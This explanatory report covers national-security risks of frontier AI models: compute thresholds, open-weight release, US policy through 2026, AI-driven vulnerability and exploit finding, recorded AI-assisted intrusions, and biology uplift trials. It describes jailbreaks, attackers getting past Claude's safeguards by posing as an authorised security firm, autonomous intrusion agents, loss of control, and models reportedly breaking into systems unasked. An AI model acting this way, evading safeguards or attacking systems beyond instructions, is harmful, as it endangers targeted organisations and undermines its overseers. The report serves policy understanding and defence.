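# National security risks of frontier AI models and the disagreement over how to regulate them

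## What are frontier AI models, and why do governments treat them as a security matter?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, summarise a legal file and answer biology questions, whereas older AI systems usually did one job, such as reading handwriting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build the best-known American models, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai build others. Governments treat these models as a security matter because the abilities that make them commercially valuable, above all their skill with software and science, are also useful to criminals, foreign intelligence services and armies.

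### Training compute and the line at 10^26

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The developer's computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The model's training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions this process takes. The research group Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), calls this total a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests.

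Several laws use training compute as a proxy to determine which models they cover. California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later retraining, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

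If all eight billion people alive each did one calculation a second without pause, they would need about 400 million years to do 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Computers need days or months. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), singled out computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum and take longer. The 10^26 threshold counts total operations, however fast a computer does them.

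xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over the line. The group put growth in the compute of the largest training runs at 4.6 times a year, so a fixed line takes in more models every year, including some that have stopped being exceptional. For its own database, described in *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI uses a moving definition instead: a frontier model is one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out. The European Union's AI Act has a fixed line ten times lower, at 10^25, and whether a law should measure compute at all is in dispute.

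### Models on a company's servers and models anyone can download

Most people use a frontier model over the internet, either by typing into an app or through software that sends requests to an interface called an API. The model runs on machines that the developer or its partners control, and the weights never leave those machines. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

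An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", though most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and anyone with the means can remove its safety training by retraining it and pass the altered copy to many others. It adds that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and releases open-weight models itself, so these admissions come from a developer of such models rather than a competitor with an interest in criticizing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that the risks spread irreversibly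 across borders after release.

Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes a model more likely to escape human control. Open-weight models also help defenders, because a hospital or a utility can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on its own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier. How much these risks and benefits matter depends on how close open-weight models are to the frontier. In November 2025 the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a series that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put the gap at less than a year.

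### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the documents developers publish

Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for a user. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account. They combine these measures so that one catches what another misses. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a long series of innocent-looking requests, that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

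Safeguards improved during 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report* update noted that skilled attackers still got past them about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7 per cent, so safeguards that block most attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. On a company's own servers, failed attempts leave a record, and the company may notice and cut the attacker off, but someone with a downloaded model can keep trying in private.

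Two kinds of document come up often in arguments about regulation. A system card describes how a developer tested a particular model and what the results were. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses severe risks from its models in general, which abilities it regards as danger thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily.

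These severe risks are usually called catastrophic risks. Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. Other states' bills use somewhat different numbers.

### Why one model serves both sides

A model that can read a program used on hospital computers and find a flaw in it can help the hospital's engineers repair the flaw, but it can also help an extortionist break in. The search is the same in both cases, so the developer often cannot tell from the request how the person will use the result. Training the model to refuse all such searches would also prevent it from helping the engineers.

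Governments have long dealt with technology that has both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares advanced models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which are dual-use technologies covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The comparison is limited because a general-purpose model, unlike a laser, isn't built for a particular purpose. It acquires many skills in the same training, some of which its developer discovers only by testing, and a customer abroad can use it without anything being shipped.

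### Four routes from a model to national harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. For national security, it is more useful to sort them by how a model could come to damage a country, and there are four main ways this could happen.

One risk is **misuse by people**, in which a criminal, a terrorist or a foreign agency uses a model to attack computer systems or work on a weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more the person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as search engines and textbooks. Under California's SB 53, which includes this idea, information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people could already find it publicly in much the same form.

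**Action by the model itself.** Developers increasingly let models run programs, browse the web and operate other software for hours at a time. Loss of control means that a model acts against or beyond its operators' instructions and they cannot promptly stop it. This can happen without a malicious user. It can also happen before a model is released to the public, because the developer's own staff use it first.

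Frontier AI models can fail in military use even when operators use them as intended, for example by misreading an image that a commander then relies on. Exposure to such failures is growing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, told the US national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also told them to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

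**Acquisition by a rival state.** A rival government may steal a model's weights, or its companies may copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. They may also build an equally good model themselves. The harm is a shift in military or economic power, which can occur without any accident or crime involving the model. US officials also worry about Americans adopting a rival's models, which could contain hidden malicious behaviour.

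One route to harm can lead to another. A rival who steals a model's weights gets them without the filters and account checks on the developer's servers, so theft can enable misuse. But the remedies often have little in common. Better filters on customers' requests don't stop a model from misbehaving inside the developer's own network. Tighter secrecy protects weights from spies but makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's safety claims. Much of the disagreement over regulation arises because people have different routes in mind.

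### The agencies involved

The US Commerce Department regulates exports of advanced AI chips and oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's main civilian body for testing AI. That body began as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Donald Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. Most of the year's disputes took place while the body was still called CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks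 including voluntary testing agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of rivals' systems.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, handles the classified side of the work and decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals protect theirs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also had "Safety" in its name until 2025, tests frontier models for the British government and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

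### US policy from 2023 to 2026

The first federal duties on frontier developers, which are no longer in force, came from Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by the dangers they might pose: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. Until the department set better criteria, the duty applied to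 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report this information but did not need the government's permission to release a model.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Grok-3, the first publicly known model to cross the general threshold, came out the following month, so there is little experience from which to judge how the order would have worked.

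For the next fifteen months the administration concentrated on removing rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an action plan against "red tape" in July 2025 and a December order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from the testing institute's name, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised, as MeriTalk reported, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute nevertheless kept evaluating models for security risks.

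The White House changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software flaws by itself. It began to consider government review of such models before release. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models.

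Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. CSIS thought the deregulatory posture was still firm, but with limits that show when a model crosses a threshold nobody had planned for. CSIS's reading fits the text of the order better, since participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government's interest in seeing the models had clearly grown, but its focus had narrowed. The Congressional Research Service notes a move away from "safety", meaning keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values, towards "security" against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

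By the autumn some of the wider concern had returned, though the commitments were again voluntary. Around the start of October, AI companies agreed with the White House to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep them from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. On 4 October Trump, who had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, as the Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's stated purpose was to keep the United States in the lead.

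## What can frontier models do for cyberattackers and defenders?

Breaking into a computer network usually takes several steps. An intruder first finds a weakness, which may be a software flaw but is often just an easily guessed password. The intruder then uses it to get in. If the weakness is a software flaw, this means writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers never intended. The intruder then moves from the first machine through the network towards whatever is worth stealing or disabling. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems in the same way, so that they can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them.

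All of this used to depend on a few skilled people. By the end of 2026, frontier models had carried out every step in tests, though mostly on systems that nobody was defending.

### Finding flaws

The best-documented model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release publicly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a month of tests by Anthropic's own staff. The testers focused on zero-days (flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them) because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published.

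Researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave a frontier model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a serious flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running the program to check. A final copy read their reports and threw out flaws that were real but unimportant.

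This simple set-up found flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

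Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. According to Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Outsiders could not check most of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of its documents, which outsiders can use to check whether it later changes them. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases.

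The people who maintain the software have rated the model's findings as less severe than the model did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck reports that, among the findings both had rated, the model called 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The maintainers' figure probably deserves more weight because they know how people use their software.

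Models can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that software relies on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers. NIST was reviewing HAWK as a possible US standard.

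The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* reports that finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in API usage. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together, while people mostly managed the project and checked computations. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

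Nobody's data was at risk, because no production system used HAWK. Reviewers also expect some candidates to fail at this stage, and researchers broke an earlier one in about an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result is notable because the people involved had to supply so little cryptographic expertise. Anthropic also announced an improved attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, called the two results very different in quality, so they are weak evidence for any general claim that AI is about to break encryption.

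### Turning a flaw into access

Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues reran an experiment on the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, using flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

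They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, which is a low rate, but all ten were fully patched.

The same work reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently, which suggests that any developer who makes a comparably good programming model will also get one that is comparably good at writing exploits.

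Anthropic was testing its own product, so benchmarks designed by others provide a useful check. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of them. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to take full control of the engine. No other model did this with any of the flaws on the standard set-up, though one did it with two flaws using proprietary tooling. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but a program scored the results and the benchmark's makers verified them.

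ExploitGym, a benchmark from four universities and research institutes, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 security flaws. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The usual security defences were off in these runs, so the scores are a poor guide to attacks on a well-configured machine, and the gap between the two models is more informative than either score.

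### Moving through a network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what models can do after breaking into a network. Its main tool is a cyber range, a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses for the model to exploit. One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

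In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore exceed the test results. But the test was easy in that no defenders watched the range and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed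 against a well-defended network.

In April, Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

Other developers were not far behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached around 22 steps on The Last Ones, about level with Mythos Preview's first result, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

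AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that projection too.

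Open-weight models matter because their users can remove the safeguards. In 2025 they trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by six to ten months, and AISI has since measured a narrower gap. AISI cautioned that the narrower gap does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In all of these tests a person told the model to attack, unlike in the cases where models broke into outside systems unasked.

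### Can cheaper models do the same?

Some security specialists think Anthropic's claims were mostly marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the launch a fantastic publicity move and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Good evidence supports Schneier's view. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. One of its five findings was a genuine vulnerability, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

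AISLE's result is weaker than it first looks, because recognising a flaw that someone else has already publicised is easier than searching an entire program for one. The curl result is harder to dismiss because the older tools had searched the code themselves.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May, as companies began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of usage credits to the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI judged it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws on the same budget. Its practical advantages lay more in ranking flaws by importance and raising fewer false alarms, since a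 model that can build an exploit can prove that the flaw is real.

The critics' case largely fails on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had rated the two models as equal because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

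Withholding one model from the public does little to stop attackers from finding security flaws, because cheaper models already find many of them. But in the spring of 2026, it did keep the public from getting a much better tool for using those flaws to break into systems.

### What attackers have actually done

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a September espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised testing by a legitimate security firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls the campaign the first documented AI-orchestrated cyberattack. People reportedly chose the targets and approved the removal of data, and AI agents did most of the work in between. An agent is a model running in a loop with software tools, so it can take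 a series of actions without a new instruction for each. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous or successful as Anthropic reported.

Anthropic later wrote that the attack was new because of the software around the model, which let the attackers chain the stages together, rather than because of the number of techniques they used. By June 2026 another source, written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), had described a similar case. A suspected China-linked group used an agent that mapped the networks of Asian technology firms and switched between tools based on its own reasoning.

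Most recorded misuse is less elaborate. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, 67.3 per cent used AI to write malicious software, and only 6.5 per cent used it to help move through networks they had already entered. The data cover only Anthropic's own customers, though, and a careful attacker has reason to prefer an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

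On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous penetration-testing tools. Some of these tools, including Artex and Cairn, are free to download. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers paired the tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Some organisations lost services and others suffered breaches.

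The methods were crude. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools typically looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting years of accumulated neglect, rather than newly discovered flaws or known ones that victims had failed to patch.

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* covers the NCSC's annual report for the year to the end of August, just before this rise. The centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in that time. Of these, 337 needed its help, and 80 of those, almost a quarter, were nationally significant. The totals cover cyberattacks in general, so they don't show how many involved AI.

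The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that in some incidents attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. In one case, a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

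On 5 December the FBI followed with a public warning that hackers were using AI for several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement, and had targeted infrastructure, government and law enforcement this way since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* connects the warning with recent break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. Officials reportedly suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex in the break-ins. US agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it.

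The only new element in these cases is software that carries an intrusion through several stages with little supervision, which lets one operator attack many targets at once for days at almost no cost. The software exploits old weaknesses. According to ITPro's account of the NCSC's annual report, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including deceptive emails and stolen logins.

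The official accounts of the autumn attacks do not describe AI writing exploits for previously unknown flaws, the more alarming ability shown in the laboratory. The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits would be the most significant development up to 2027. VulnCheck data for the first half of 2026, which Garrity discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), showed far more reported flaws than before, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow from the previous year.

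This is limited reassurance, because victims may never notice an attack through an unknown flaw, and investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes one case in which AI use could be proved only because the attackers had left their development tools on a machine that Sophos could examine.

### The race between the patch and the attack

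After someone finds a software flaw, defenders still have to get a patch written and installed. By convention, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Releasing a patch also helps attackers locate the flaw, because they can compare the new version with the old one and see what changed. They can then use the flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

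The timeline below follows an imaginary flaw in a program that hospitals use. The two weeks for writing the patch match the average Anthropic reports for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, and the last line follows the 45-day convention. The other intervals are assumptions.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A defender's model finds the flaw |
| 7 | Reviewers confirm it and tell the maintainers |
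| 21 | The maintainers publish a patch |
| 22 | An attacker who has studied the patch has a working exploit |
| 51 | A hospital installs the patch, 30 days after its release |
| 66 | The finder publishes the technical details |

The hospital is exposed to this attacker for 29 days, from day 22 to day 51. If writing the exploit took three weeks instead of one day, the attacker would be ready on day 42 and the exposure would last nine days. A model that speeds up exploit writing that much therefore more than triples the hospital's exposure, even if it never discovers a flaw. If the hospital installed the patch within three days, the exposure would fall from 29 days to two. Writing the patch faster would not shorten the exposure, since the attacker and the hospital both start when the patch is released.

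It is realistic to assume that attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within one day. Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of it. Exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models, took them 36 hours. ExploitBench is also realistic in giving the model the patch, which attackers have on the day it is released.

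Faster patching does help with a different danger, that an attacker independently finds the same flaw before day 21. Garrity found 18 cases in Anthropic's records where someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so an attacker might also find a flaw without Anthropic's report.

Over the long run, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence. Developers can also scan code before releasing it, when there are no users to protect and no patch to distribute. The director of operations at Britain's NCSC said that AI was finding weaknesses in government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An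 Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

Old systems are the problem with this view. Much of the equipment in power plants and waterworks is hard to patch and was never designed to be connected to the internet. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that in the near term organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

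### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to get software repaired before such models become common. At its launch in April, the company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also provided $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators and suppliers in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Repairing widely shared code before then would protect everyone who depends on it, including organisations that never see the model.

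The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic said that by 22 May most had each found hundreds of serious ones, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, fared worse. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

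In September, five months into the project, Garrity found 202 repairs listed for 26,153 findings, or 0.8 per cent. That percentage understates the project's results, because maintainers had received only about 2,500 of the findings and had fixed roughly 8 per cent of those. The total also appears to continue Anthropic's count of flaws in open-source projects, which stood at 23,019 in May, and so to exclude what companies repaired in their own products. The 202 repairs come from Anthropic's detailed ledger, but its dashboard showed 421. Even by the higher count, most of the flaws reported to maintainers were still open.

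The results support early access for companies that can repair their own code and distribute the update, but they give less support to the idea that a head start in finding flaws protects everybody else. A long list of unpatched vulnerabilities is also a valuable target for theft. Glasswing could not have prevented most of the attacks that the NCSC described in November, because improving code does not fix weak passwords. Anthropic has since put more into repair, including $35 million in credits for open-source projects, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

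Selective access also gives private companies unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access. OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations. It runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) mentions, and has a security version of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

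People outside these programmes get models with stricter safeguards, which can hinder legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged that its filters might block some legitimate security tasks.

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as Glasswing had accepted. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals on any paid plan can apply. Wider access reaches more defenders who need help, but Anthropic must also vet far more applicants, any of whom could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

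## Could frontier models help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon?

Researchers cannot let anyone build a weapon of mass destruction to see whether a model helps, so they rely on written questions, exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and laboratory work with safer materials. These tests are less direct than those for hacking, in which a model can attack a simulated network from beginning to end. Models now answer the written questions better than most specialists do. In laboratory work, the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models of late 2026. Trained scientists appear to gain more from models than beginners do.

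Most of this work concerns biology. Anthropic made biological weapons a major early focus of its testing because the consequences could be so severe.

### Measuring uplift

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group of people who have other tools but no model. Suppose 10 out of 100 beginners finish a laboratory task using search engines, videos and textbooks, and 15 out of 100 finish it when they also have a model. The model has raised the success rate by half, but without the comparison group, researchers would credit it with all 15 successes.

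A model's help should be measured against what the person could do without it. A beginner working alone has the internet and perhaps some books, so a patient explanation of a standard method may help a lot. A trained scientist already knows the method and can ask colleagues about anything unfamiliar. A model helps the scientist if it replaces a specialist whom nobody on the team knows, or if it finishes weeks of analysis in a day. Secrecy also matters, because someone planning an attack cannot safely ask colleagues revealing questions.

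### What models know

The best-known question-based test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. It has 279 questions on carrying out laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and 172 of them require interpreting images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of the test on another model, explains that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, and a high score does not mean that a model could guide someone through a whole weapons project.

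In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In autumn 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. The model's score excludes any questions it refused and comes from a version without the biological filters that apply to customers. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only about three points lower and did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on two other biology tests.

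A model's knowledge is of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices took several biology tests on a computer, some with models and some with only ordinary internet access. Models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and novices who used them often scored close to experts or above them. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, but accuracy with models was about 3.4 times accuracy without them, which is still a large effect.

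### What beginners did in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of whether such gains carry over to physical work. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier published studies of hands-on laboratory work had been short or had ten participants or fewer.

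In an eight-week experiment in the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI models. The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

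The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models and five without completed all three. These numbers are so small that two more successes among the model users would have put that group ahead.

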